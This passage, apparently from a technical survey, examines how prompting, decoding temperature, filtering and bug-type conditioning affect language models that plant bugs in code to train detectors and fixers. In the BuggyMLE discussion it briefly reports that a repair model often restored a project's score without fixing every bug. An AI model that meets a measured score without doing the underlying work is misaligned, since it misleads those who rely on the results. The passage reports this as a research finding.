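Raising probabilities to the power $\gamma$ is the same as applying a temperature of $1/\gamma$. Here the power applies to whole answers, so the calculation with 101 finished programs holds without the complications of choosing token by token. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $\gamma$ is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. The shallow bug's share then rises from 30% to 95% in the model's own distribution, so even sampling at temperature 1 will produce it almost every time.

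It's hard to say how strong the effect is in a real injector. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but one can't simply put these numbers into the formula, because they were fitted to average log-probabilities per token and $\beta$ differs between training runs. The derivation also assumes that the answers are equally good, but raters who had asked for a subtle bug might well have marked down a shallow one, which would counteract the effect. Zhang and colleagues' main tests were on poems, stories and jokes. For poems, they scored variety by how different the answers' embeddings were, and followed one family of 70-billion-parameter models through its training. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training.

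In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) study 15 tasks, including code, and find that preference training is often not the main cause of lost variety. They compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, drawing 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. One version, trained on worked solutions from just two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety at that stage and only another 4 percentage points in preference training. A version trained on answers from a wider range of sources lost 38% at first and then 23 points in preference training. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original variety. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

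The outputs narrowed in meaning more than in wording, which stayed varied or became more so. An injector with the same problem would write many different patches that contain much the same mistake. For MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct programs. The rest came from the model writing fewer wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test whether this also makes a model's programs less varied when someone asks for wrong ones.

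Training doesn't always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. After 200 attempts per file, 88% of the usable patches from the injector they fine-tuned on reversed bug fixes were unique, compared with 62% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general model they only prompted.

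In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the user prompts the model for, say, five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, and changes neither the model nor the decoder. This helps because the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different jokes, whereas a request for one gets the most typical joke. With this prompt, the variety of the poems stayed at around 30% through the later training stages. LLMorpheus gets much of its output similarly, by requesting three replacements at once.

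Karouzos and colleagues tested one inference-time change, switching off the model's written reasoning, and it brought back almost no variety. They conclude that inference-time changes alone cannot fix the collapse, but this may not hold for asking the model for lists, which they did not test.

Training on narrow data can make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with questions from an ordinary prompt and rose to 37.5% with questions from the best version of verbalized sampling. The experiment measured problem solving, and it's an open question whether an error detector would respond the same way.

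### The request, the injector and the filter

A plain request for a bug probably produces textbook examples under any decoding rule. *Synthetic Students* (2024) had language models write the sort of bugs that programming students make. The models produced too many bugs of certain types under all three prompts tested, and they often added a comment pointing out the bug. Telling the models how common each type was among real students brought their output closer to the real distribution. Designers of injection prompts clearly expect shallow answers. The prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), for example, forbids using a variable before its declaration.

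Kiele and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the prompt matters, because they kept the temperature at 0 throughout. They gave five models a problem, a correct solution and an instruction to add a subtle bug. One version of the prompt also included the problem's existing tests, which the buggy code had to pass. A much larger set of hidden tests then checked whether the code was broken. Including the existing tests in the prompt raised the share of attempts that passed them but failed a hidden test from 12.2% to 87.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and from 23.0% to 79.1% on MBPP.

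Greedy decoding can produce bugs that pass a basic set of tests if the prompt makes such a bug the most probable answer. Showing the model the tests may not be enough without a clear instruction to evade them. Kiele and colleagues point to an earlier tool whose prompt included the tests only as background, and which did slightly worse with them than without. They also found that putting the tests in their own prompt made successful bugs far more common, but no more subtle as measured by the share of hidden tests they failed, which was about the same with or without the tests in the prompt.

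A weak injector can also produce undefined names because it doesn't know which names exist. This may explain the unknown methods and variables that Wang and colleagues found in mutants that would not compile, but they didn't break their counts down by decoding method. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) did compare greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.8, but for accidental errors in ordinary coding tasks, where the models had to use programming interfaces that were new to them. Without any information about the interface, 82% of the sampled attempts failed because the model chose the wrong function, and this fell to between 11% and 13% when the prompt included examples. Greedy decoding showed the same pattern, so the model's knowledge mattered more for these errors than the decoding method. Sampling also gave less variety within each task than chance would predict. Among tasks with at least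 one failure in five samples, between 38% and 53% had more than one kind of failure, while shuffling the failures at random between tasks would have given 61% to 80%.

The filter can then increase the share of superficial bugs. Suppose again that 30% of an injector's bugs are shallow and 70% are subtle, and that the tests catch every shallow bug but only 40% of the subtle ones. Out of every 100 bugs, a pipeline that keeps only those that make a test fail will keep 30 shallow bugs and 28 subtle ones. Filtering has raised the shallow share from 30% to 52% without any change to the decoding.

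Filters and greedy decoding can also reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues' pipeline uses greedy decoding for the first attempt on each file, so an undefined name in code that the tests run would end the search before any sampled attempt. Their manual check for trivial edits helps only if the reviewers count an undefined name as trivial.

### Greedy and sampled bugs compared

Superficial bugs sometimes persist even when an injector samples its outputs, so greedy decoding can't be the whole cause. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain request for bugs still led to superficial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, even though reinforcement learning relies on sampled attempts.

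The obvious experiment is to give one injector the same prompts under greedy decoding and under random sampling, then count the undefined names or measure the depth of the bugs. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is LLMorpheus, which ran the same prompts five times at each of four temperatures. These are the results for Complex.js, a library for complex numbers:

| Temperature | Different mutants over five runs | Mutants found in all five runs |
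|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,217 | 1,181 (97%) |
| 0.25 | 2,354 | 447 (19%) |
| 0.5 | 3,196 | 205 (6.4%) |
| 1 | 4,200 | 17 (0.4%) |

This is strong evidence that greedy decoding causes repetition, but there is little sign that it makes the bugs shallower. In one run across all 13 packages, 47% of the mutants survived the tests at temperature 0 and 45% survived at temperature 1. JavaScript, like Python, usually raises an error for an undefined name only when it reaches that line, so a test that runs the line will normally kill the mutant. If greedy decoding had produced far more undefined names, the tests should have killed a noticeably larger share of its mutants, but they killed 48% at temperature 0 and 51% at temperature 1.

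Survival is only a rough guide to a bug's depth, because weak tests and equivalent mutants also raise the survival rate. A manual check of 517 survivors found that about 20% were equivalent to the original code. One package, `q`, accounted for more than half of all survivors. LLMorpheus chooses the fragment to replace and asks the model only for the replacement. The model doesn't have to decide where to put the bug or copy the rest of the function, so we can't tell from this experiment whether copying causes the undefined names.

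## How much does random sampling help?

Researchers were sampling bugs from language models before anyone prompted a chat model for them. *DeepMutants* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2021) hid one token of a Java method and used a small model to estimate what belonged in the gap. It set the original token's probability to zero, so that the code would always change, and sampled a replacement in proportion to the other probabilities. This produced wrong operators, wrong variables and calls to the wrong function. A larger model, the detector, learned to predict whether a method had a bug and which token was wrong. The two models trained together, so the first replacements were nearly random and easy to spot, and later ones fitted the surrounding code better.

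For comparison, Richter and Wehrheim trained the same kind of detector on bugs generated by fixed rules, with each replacement picked at random from those the rules permitted. They tested both detectors on real bugs from open-source Java projects.

| Real bugs | Number | Located after training on rule-made bugs | Located after training on the model's bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | 171 | 35.6% | 43.3% |
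| Wrong variable | 118 | 18.5% | 32.5% |
| Wrong function | 839 | 3.9% | 8.7% |

Training on the model's bugs produced a better detector in every row, though it still failed to locate most real bugs. It improved less evenly at judging whether a method had a bug at all. Accuracy rose from 58% to 71% for wrong variables and from 57% to 62% for wrong operators, but for wrong functions both detectors were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On artificial bugs made by the rules, the detector trained on such bugs did better, locating 85% of the wrong variables compared with 49% for the other. A test on those bugs alone would therefore have favoured the detector that did worse on real code.

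Both injectors drew at random, so this experiment compares the distributions they drew from, not sampling with greedy decoding. Richter and Wehrheim also tried drawing more bugs from the rules, with new ones on every pass through the training data. The detector then located 85% of the artificial wrong variables, up from 81% with one bug per method. But more draws from the rules' poor distribution didn't help with the real ones. The detector located 18% of those, down from 21% with a fixed set of bugs, a difference of about four bugs.

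### Temperature and the tail of unlikely tokens

Today's injectors usually write a whole edit, one token at a time. Before each token, the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $u_i$, and temperature $T$ turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

This is the same rule as before, written in terms of scores.

Sampling at temperature 1 can derail a text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced this problem to the tail of the distribution, which consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often enough to cause it. For example, if an injector writes 500 tokens, and at each step the right token has a probability of 99.9% and the unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1%, then 39% of the outputs at temperature 1 will contain at least one unsuitable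 token. At temperature 0.6, at most 0.5% will.

Holtzman and colleagues' own remedy was nucleus sampling, which cuts the tail off. One picks a threshold $p$, such as 0.9, and keeps the smallest set $V$ of most probable tokens for which

$$\sum_{i \in V} p_i \ge p.$$

The decoder then rescales the probabilities in $V$ to add up to one and samples from them. In the merge function, where the model gave `<=` 60%, `<` 30% and `==` 10%, a threshold of 0.9 removes `==` and leaves the other two with 67% and 33%. The advantage over top-k sampling, which always keeps the same number of tokens, is that the size of $V$ changes from token to token with the model's uncertainty.

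For an injector that mostly copies, however, nucleus sampling can remove the bugs along with the slips. Suppose the model gives `<=` a probability of 96% and `<` 3%. A threshold of 0.95 leaves only `<=`, so decoding is greedy at this token and can't produce the boundary bug. This should be less of a problem for an injector that first describes its bug in words, because the main choice then comes where many continuations are plausible. There seems to be no published test of nucleus sampling for bug injection. Holtzman and colleagues tested it on open-ended prose, and noted that blandness and repetition cause less trouble in tasks where the input largely determines the output.

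### Six temperatures compared

Chen and colleagues provide the best data on temperature. They ran their injector, trained on reversed bug fixes, ten times on each of 50 Python files at each of six temperatures. The average entropy of bug types within a file was 0.527 bits at temperature 0, 1.153 at 0.4, 1.173 at 0.6 and 0.714 at 1.0. The share of usable bugs fell from 69.0% at temperature 0 to 23.4% at 1.0. Chen and colleagues conclude that moderate temperatures give the most variety and that higher ones reduce both variety and usability.

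They are right about usability, but the drop in entropy may come entirely from the small-sample bias, since only two or three usable bugs remain per file at temperature 1.0. For comparison, an injector that always picks among four bug types with equal probability has a true entropy of 2 bits at every temperature. The last column of this table gives the average entropy one would measure for this injector with the same number of attempts and the same share of usable bugs.

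| Temperature | Usable | Measured entropy | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.0% | 0.527 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 0.6 | about 47% | 1.173 bits | 1.35 bits |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 0.714 bits | 0.74 bits |

(The yardstick assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be usable. The 47% comes from a later experiment with the same injector and temperature.)

Between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, the yardstick falls by 0.61 bits even though its distribution stays the same. The real injector's measured entropy falls by only 0.46 bits, so its distribution probably didn't narrow and may have widened. Between 0 and 0.6, the yardstick falls while the injector's measured entropy more than doubles, so the gain from sampling is real and the raw figures understate it.

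Temperature 0.6 is still the better choice for this injector. A usable bug takes about 2.1 attempts at 0.6 and 4.3 at 1.0. The steep drop in usable bugs probably has to do with the output format, since git rejects a patch if the lines around the change don't match the file, and one miscopied token is enough to create a mismatch. *LLMorpheus*, whose model writes only a short fragment, had a much smaller drop, producing 8% fewer mutants at temperature 1 than at temperature 0.

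### Why temperature 0 gave any variety

The 0.527 bits at temperature 0 are roughly what you would get if six of seven usable bugs in each file were of one type and the seventh were of another.

Part of the explanation is that the same prompt can get slightly different token scores on different runs, which can tip a near tie between two tokens. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes these differences mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, and it can affect the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

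*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The greedy output for one prompt changed at the 58th token when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one. With 32 or 128 copies, the output matched the single-copy output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch size and found that 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminates the problem.

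The effect also varies a lot between models. With CodeLlama-13b at temperature 0, 96% to 100% of the mutants that *LLMorpheus* produced for a package appeared in all five runs. With Llama 3.3, a newer 70-billion-parameter model, the share was 28% to 59%.

Inconsistent labelling could have the same effect on entropy. If a language model assigns the bug types and sometimes gives the same patch different labels, even identical patches will seem varied. A count of distinct patches at temperature 0 would help distinguish the two causes, but Chen and colleagues report this count only for temperature 0.6.

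### More kinds of bug, but not clearly deeper ones

Higher entropy doesn't imply deeper bugs, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how hard the bugs from each temperature were to detect or repair.

Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation*, had eight language models plant faults in four control systems, including those of a fridge and a pacemaker, at six temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Their quality score is higher for faults that few tests detect, so it measures how hard a fault is to trigger. The score fell slightly, from 0.606 at the lowest temperature to 0.586 at the highest, so there was no sign that higher temperatures produce faults that are harder to trigger.

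The share of duplicates hardly changed either, going from 26.3% to 25.5%. In *LLMorpheus*, by contrast, the number of different mutants more than tripled between temperatures 0 and 1. However, *LLMorpheus* counts different texts, while Valle and colleagues count two mutants as duplicates if the same tests detect them and their outputs match. The results could both be right if a high temperature mostly produces new ways to write the same faults. The choice of temperatures or prompts could also explain the difference. In *LLMorpheus*, the number of different mutants nearly doubled between 0 and 0.25, and Valle and colleagues tested nothing below 0.2. Their prompts also asked for several mutants in one reply, which produces some variety at any temperature.

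An experiment by Kiele and colleagues would be a good starting point for measuring how deep the bugs are, because it includes both basic and hidden tests. At temperature 0, when the prompt didn't include the basic tests, those tests caught 68% to 87% of the attempts on HumanEval, depending on the model. Repeating this at temperature 0.6 would show whether sampling makes bugs from the same prompt harder to catch.

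Er and colleagues compare temperatures, but only for repair. GPT-4 repaired 20 short faulty programs three times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, and 70%, 67% and 62% of the repairs worked. The drop from 70% to 62% is five repairs out of 60, which could easily be chance. Averaged over all 20 programs, the text similarity in their tables is 0.74 at temperature 0 and 0.73 at temperature 1, although they describe the repairs as becoming much more varied as the temperature rises. These results are weak evidence about injection, because a faulty program leaves little room for variation in its repair, whereas an injector can break a correct program in many places.

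### More attempts per file

When Chen and colleagues went from 5 to 200 attempts per file at a temperature of 0.6, the measured entropy rose from 0.583 to 2.063 bits and was still rising slowly at 200 attempts.

Part of this rise again comes from the larger sample, since the yardstick injector would go from 0.78 to 1.98 bits over the same range. The result for 5 attempts also gives another check on the temperature experiment. If the 47% holds for the first few attempts, five attempts at temperature 0.6 leave about as many usable bugs per file as ten at 1.0, and entropy was higher at 1.0 (0.714 bits against 0.583).

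After 200 attempts there are about 95 usable bugs per file, so sample size no longer distorts the entropy much and it is fair to compare injectors. Chen and colleagues ran the same test on the general model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using a prompt from SWE-smith that asks it to put a bug into existing code. Its share of usable bugs was similar, at 44.1%, but its entropy reached only 1.22 bits, compared with 2.063 for the trained injector. These values are equivalent to 2.3 and 4.2 equally common bug types. The general model also produced more duplicates, with 61.74% of its patches unique, compared with 88.27% for the trained injector.

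Sampling thus can't make up for a narrow distribution, even with 200 attempts. However, some of the gap between the general model and the trained injector could come from the general model having less code to break. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the SWE-smith prompt restricts its edits to the functions or classes that a real bug fix had changed, while the injector may edit the whole file.

### Sampling and filtering in practice

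A sensible procedure is to sample many attempts at a moderate temperature, remove duplicate patches, drop any that a static checker flags, run the tests, and limit how many bugs of each type to keep. A static checker finds faults such as undefined names without running the code. It should count only warnings that the original file doesn't already trigger.

Checks for invalid code and duplicates belong before the tests, because testing takes most of the machine time. The model is often inexpensive. In its main run, *LLMorpheus* collected 9,967 suggestions for $3.62. Of these, 29% were not valid code and about 4% were copies of the original or of each other. Testing the remaining 6,712 took about seven hours.

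This calculation is for 50 files and an injector like the one Chen and colleagues trained. The shares of repeated and usable patches are close to theirs. The 10% for the static checker and the running times are guesses. The token costs assume 9,000 tokens per attempt, 1,000 per type label and a price of 50 cents per million tokens.

| Step | Bugs left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make 200 attempts per file | 10,000 | $45 |
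| Remove repeated patches (12%) | 8,800 | seconds |
| Drop what a static checker finds (10%) | 7,920 | about 1 machine-hour |
| Run the tests, keep patches that break one (47%) | 3,720 | 132 machine-hours, at one minute each |
| Label the types, keep at most five of each per file | 1,200 | $2 |

The last step deliberately discards more usable bugs than any other step. Suppose the 74 bugs left in a typical file split 33, 20, 11, 6, 3 and 1 across six types. A limit of five per type leaves 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1, or 24 bugs, and raises the entropy of the types from 2.0 to 2.45 bits.

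Comparing the text of the bugs won't catch every repetition. In the merge function, `start < merged[-1][1]` and `merged[-1][1] > start` are the same boundary bug. After running the tests, one can find bugs in the same file that fail exactly the same tests and compare their outputs, as Valle and colleagues do.

The limit also affects how best to distribute the attempts. By the 200th attempt on a file, the most common types have long since reached five, so most new bugs are discarded. Spreading the same 10,000 attempts over 250 tested files instead of 50 gives 40 attempts per file. Each file then yields about 12 bugs after the limit, for a total of about 3,100 instead of 1,200. Making hundreds of attempts on one file makes sense mainly when tested code is scarce or when the rare types are the ones that matter.

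## Does it help to tell the model what kind of bug to write?

Random sampling can only draw from the distribution that the model already has. Conditioning, which means telling the model what to write, changes the distribution itself. It splits the choice of a bug into two draws. First, an ordinary program picks a type of bug, a place in the code or both, with probabilities that the designer sets. Then the model writes a bug that fits. If the program picks type $k$ with probability $q_k$, and the model writes bug $b$ for that type with probability $p(b \mid k)$, the overall chance of getting $b$ is

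$$\sum_k q_k \, p(b \mid k).$$

Greedy decoding removes the randomness from $p$ but does not change $q$. Here are four instructions for the merge function, each with a bug a model might well write in response.

| Instruction | Possible bug | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Get a boundary wrong | `start < merged[-1][1]` | intervals that touch |
| Update a value wrongly | `merged[-1][1] = end` | one interval inside another |
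| Assume something the input doesn't guarantee | `in intervals` instead of `in sorted(intervals)` | intervals out of order |
| Let data leak from one call to the next | `merged=[]` becomes a default argument | a second call |

The last bug works because Python creates a default argument once, when it defines the function. If a program calls this version with [1, 3] and then with [5, 6], the second call returns both intervals.

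With a plain request, greedy decoding would produce at most one of these bugs. If the four instructions are drawn equally often, it can produce all four, which gives a bug-type entropy of 2 bits. Repeating an instruction still produces the same bug, so a fifth bug requires either a fifth instruction or random sampling in the second draw.

### Giving the model a type

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* follows this design closely. For each bug, a program randomly picks whether to add, delete or change a line, one of five broad bug types, and the lines the model may choose from. The types come from a 1992 classification of software defects and cover assignments, checks, algorithms, the use of outside libraries, and timing or data formats. The paper's reason for assigning a type is that a model otherwise tends to settle on one family of bugs, usually faulty checks.

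The five types divide into 23 subtypes, such as a list whose entries all refer to the same object. The default rules of two mutation tools, PIT and mutmut, can produce only 10 of these. In a pilot, frontier models repaired at least 90% of the bugs made by such rules. In the finished collection, before the easiest examples were removed, nine models repaired between 67% and 85% of the programs. But many of those programs contain two to four bugs, so the lower rates don't show that a single bug of an assigned type is harder to repair, let alone detect.

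The second draw still depends on which model injects the bug. Three models wrote bugs for the main part of the benchmark under the same instructions. On average, fixers repaired 79% of the programs with bugs from GPT-5.1-Codex and 68% of those with bugs from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Showing the model a list of bug types is weaker than assigning it one. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller open model each add one bug per program to thousands of competition programs in C++, Python and Java. The prompt listed five types, including loop errors and faulty conditions, and the model chose one and reported its choice. The mix of types in the resulting 8,808 programs with injected bugs therefore depended on the model's choices.

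A third option is to ask for one bug of every type that fits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *FormalRx* for translations of mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a language that a computer can check. A translation can compile and still mean something different from the original statement. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. They reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations by hand and sorted such errors into 28 types. For each of 17,825 correct translations, a model then identified which types could apply and wrote one faulty version per type.

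This gave about 70,000 candidates, roughly four per statement, of which 56,673 compiled. The same model then separately relabelled the compiled ones, and 52,521 passed this check.

Wang, Huang and colleagues trained a detector with eight billion parameters on the results. On injected errors held back from training, it identified the correct error type 64% of the time, up from 17% before training. Its accuracy in detecting whether a translation was faulty improved less, from 74% to 83%. About three quarters of the test translations were faulty, so flagging all of them would have scored about 75%.

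On two collections of naturally occurring errors, training raised the detector's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.2% and from 68.1% to 69.6%. The detector learned to recognise the 28 types but became only slightly better at judging real translations. We can't tell whether specifying the types helped or hurt, because no second detector was trained on errors from a plain request.

### Matching a target distribution

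If the designer knows how common each type of bug is in practice, the first draw can use those frequencies. *Synthetic Students* tried to get the same effect by writing the frequencies into the prompt. GPT-4 received five Java programs and wrote 125 bugs under each of three prompts. One prompt only asked for bugs, another listed 18 types of student error, and the third added how common each type was, based on a study of 37 million compilations of student code.

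| Error | Students | Types and frequencies | Types only | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched parentheses | 33.1% | 17.6% | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| Wrong types in a method call | 19.4% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Stray semicolon after `if`, `for` or `while` | 2.1% | 8.0% | 11.2% | 0.8% |
| Undeclared or uninitialised variable | not listed | 0% | 0% | 7.2% |
| Off-by-one error | not listed | 0.8% | 0% | 18.4% |
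| Other logic error | not listed | 0% | 0.8% | 19.2% |

With the plain request, 68.8% of the bugs fit none of the 18 types. This fell to 6.4% when the prompt listed the types and 9.6% when it also gave their frequencies. The study found no significant difference between the students' errors and those from the frequency prompt. However, its test statistic and p-value are consistent with a comparison of three broad groups of errors, and some individual types were still far from their target frequencies. GPT-4 wrote stray semicolons almost four times as often as students did, and mismatched parentheses about half as often.

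The guidance also made the bugs shallower. It eliminated undeclared variables, but off-by-one and other logic errors fell from 37.6% of the bugs to 0.8%. The students' list consisted mostly of mistakes that a compiler catches, so matching it more closely made the bugs more superficial, and getting deeper bugs would require a target that contains them.

A second experiment covered only off-by-one errors in loops over arrays, divided into four kinds. Among students, 64.6% of these errors went past the end of the array. GPT-4 produced this kind 30% of the time when the prompt stated the student figure, and 21% of the time when the prompt only listed the four kinds. In both cases, GPT-4 spread its bugs across the four kinds much more evenly than students do.

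*Synthetic Students* suggests the better method of drawing bug types at random in code, so the model never has to reproduce a percentage. In 100 draws, the share of the most common type would typically be within about five percentage points of 64.6%, if the model writes the type of bug it is given.

### Forbidding easy bugs

A prompt can also rule out kinds of bug. The one in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* forbids typos, stray commas and names used before their declaration. But the benchmark's list of example subtypes includes "Name Error", defined as using a variable before it is assigned or defined. An injector that receives both the prompt and the list therefore gets conflicting instructions.

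Even a ban that works perfectly adds little variety. In the earlier example with one shallow bug and a hundred subtle ones, removing the shallow bug raises the probability of each subtle one from 0.7% to only 1%. Greedy decoding then returns only the subtle bug that is slightly more likely than the others. The ban also doesn't prevent easy bugs that the designer forgot to mention, such as a missing import.

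No published work seems to compare the same injection prompt with and without a ban on certain bugs. The closest evidence is the student experiment, where undeclared variables fell from 9 of 125 bugs to none without a ban, because the prompt listed other types to write. A static checker excludes undefined names more reliably than a ban, since it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

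### Choosing the place

Choosing the location at random spreads bugs over the whole program. If nearly every bug were in a comparison, a detector trained on them might simply learn to flag comparisons. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* rules out lines that a program can't safely delete or edit, such as function headers. Its optional check also runs the tests on the correct program first and excludes any line that no test executes, since the tests could never expose a bug there.

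Ibrahimzada and colleagues' BugFarm lets GPT-3.5-turbo edit only the statements that a detector attends to least. It finds them from the detector's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the detector's representation of the code. BugFarm averages each token's weights across the detector's layers, marks the tenth of tokens with the lowest averages, and chooses the statements with the largest share of marked tokens. It discards a bug if the edited statements are no longer among the least attended.

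In one test, a CodeBERT detector trained on bugs from the rival tool LEAM missed 58.5% of BugFarm's bugs and 41.7% of those from μBERT, the fill-in-the-gap tool. Its false-alarm rate was just under 3% in both cases, so the gap wasn't simply due to the detector flagging code less readily in one set. With detectors trained on real bugs, the gap shrank to about four percentage points for CodeBERT and almost nothing for NatGen.

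Location may not be the whole explanation, because BugFarm also changes more statements per bug (an average of 3.2, compared with 2.0 for μBERT) and uses a different model to write them. Its bugs were also harder to repair. A fixer repaired 28% of them, compared with 36% of LEAM's and 49% of μBERT's.

Ibrahimzada and colleagues recommend using these bugs only to test detectors. They argue that the buggy and correct versions look so similar to the detector that training on them can't help and may do harm. But they didn't test this, and training could plausibly help, because it can change which statements a detector attends to, and the examples a detector gets wrong contain patterns it hasn't learned.

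Some bugs have a cause in one file and a symptom in another. Suppose a calendar program calls the merge function on a day's meetings and lists the gaps between the results as free time. With the boundary bug, meetings from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 stay separate, so the calendar lists a free slot from 3 to 3 even though its own code is correct.

*SWE-Hub* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2026) describes a Bug Agent that deliberately creates faults of this sort. It looks for cases where one module breaks an assumption that another relies on, or where a configuration change alters behaviour elsewhere. It then writes a report like one a user might file, giving the symptoms and the steps to reproduce them but not the cause. This is suitable for training fixers, which have to find the cause themselves. A critic's training data also needs the cause, which the recorded edit supplies. A detector that sees only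 one file at a time may be unable to find such a bug, however many examples it trains on.

### Setting the difficulty

Researchers can also tell an injector how large a change to make. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent machine-learning projects that worked, but no list of bug types. They also gave it a budget, meaning the number of files, lines and separate blocks of lines it had to change. A change counted only if the program then crashed or its score dropped by clearly more than the normal variation between runs. If a change failed the checks, the agent got feedback and could try again up to five times.

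They built four levels of difficulty from 22 projects, with 1, 5, 10 and roughly 50 bugs per project, and tested how well 14 models fixed them. The best model solved 95% of projects with one bug and 9% of those with about 50. A project counted as solved only if the model repaired every bug, so part of this drop would occur even if the bugs were no harder. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.5% of the single-bug projects. If it repaired each bug independently at that rate, it would fully repair about 63% of projects with 10 bugs and 10% of those with 50.

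In fact, it solved only 13.6% of the projects with 10 bugs, so something else made them harder. One reason is that it often restored a project's score without fixing all the bugs.

More bugs make repair harder, but they can make detection easier, because a verifier needs to notice only one bug to give the right verdict. If it has an independent 60% chance of missing each bug, it will wrongly pass 60% of programs with one bug but 0.6% of programs with ten. A budget that produces hard training examples for a fixer could therefore produce easy ones for a verifier. Wu and colleagues note that their difficulty index ignores semantic complexity, which is close to what depth means here.

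Their results do suggest a better way to make bugs hard. Some of the injected bugs were visible, lowering the score the project printed during development, while others were silent and affected only its final predictions. In one case, shifting the labels by one position left the printed score at 0.953 but reduced the real score to 0.017. Every model they examined repaired fewer of the silent bugs than of the visible ones. A designer could ask for silent bugs directly, whatever the size of the edit.

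Mixing levels of difficulty also helped in training, though this result is again for repair. Wu and colleagues trained a small fixer on easy tasks only, hard tasks only, or the full range. On projects with one bug, the easy-only version solved 50%, the hard-only version 23% and the full-range version 73%. With ten bugs, they solved 0%, 9% and 18%. There are only 22 projects at each bug count, so one project is 4.5 percentage points.

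### Planning first, and picking from several bugs

An injector can partly condition itself by describing the bug before it edits the code. The description makes it easier for the injector to depart from the original code, especially for bugs that need several edits, and a critic can also train on it.

Kiele and colleagues' prompt asks for such a plan, and SWE-at-Scale+, a version of Chen and colleagues' injector, works from bug patterns described in words. FormalRx does something similar: its model decides which types of error apply before it writes any. Nobody seems to have compared the same injector with and without a plan, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Planning also can't make greedy decoding varied, because the model will write the same plan each time.

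One way around this is to ask for several plans in one reply, as in verbalized sampling, where the model is asked for several answers. The model is less likely to repeat itself when its earlier plans are in the context. A program can then pick one plan at random for the model to carry out.

Another option is to generate many bugs and keep the best. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* generates 20 single-line bugs per task, keeps those that make a test fail, and combines some of them into programs with several bugs. Nine models then try to repair the resulting programs. If at least seven repair a program correctly and without unnecessary edits, it is discarded as too easy. This removed 1,838 of 7,589 programs.

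The same method could select bugs that a detector misses, but it would also collect labelling mistakes. Suppose that 2% of the programs labelled "buggy" are in fact correct, and that a detector misses 20% of the real bugs and passes 95% of the correct programs. Of the "buggy" programs that it passes, almost 9% will be mislabelled, more than four times the share before selection. The candidates therefore need a reliable check, such as a failing test, before they are selected for difficulty.

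### Missing types, wrong labels and stereotypes

A list of bug types can only contain what its designers thought of. The list in *Tricky²* leaves out errors in concurrency, memory management and system-level interfaces. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* drops the 1992 classification's category for faults that need a change of design, because editing a line can't create them. FormalRx has catch-all types, such as "conclusion error", but these specify where an injector should put the mistake and little about what it should be.

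The labeled bug type can also be wrong, or the code may have no bug. Granger and colleagues checked only that their programs had valid syntax or compiled, which lets through edits that don't change what the program does and undefined names in Python. For FormalRx, a manual check of 200 examples found 98% of the labels correct. But the same model wrote and checked the errors, so the automatic check may miss the injector's mistakes. A wrong type mainly matters for critics, which learn to name the error. A verifier can still learn from the example as long as the code is faulty.

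Wu and colleagues use a stricter check, applying each edit on its own to the clean project and measuring whether the score changes. Edits with no effect become "decoys", which don't count as bugs. Many of their injected bugs come with a comment that justifies the change. A training pipeline should remove such comments, as well as the ones GPT-4 added to its student-style bugs. Otherwise, the detector may learn to detect the comments instead of the bugs.

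Even when the prompt names the right type of bug, a model may write the most stereotyped example of it. When the prompt in *Synthetic Students* asked for off-by-one errors without listing the kinds, GPT-4 never wrote a loop that missed only the last element, although this kind made up 7.5% of the students' errors. When the prompt listed this kind, 21% of the generated bugs were examples of it. Asking for narrower types can therefore produce bugs that a broad type misses, but someone has to know about those types first.

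## Are bugs more realistic when they come from ordinary development work?

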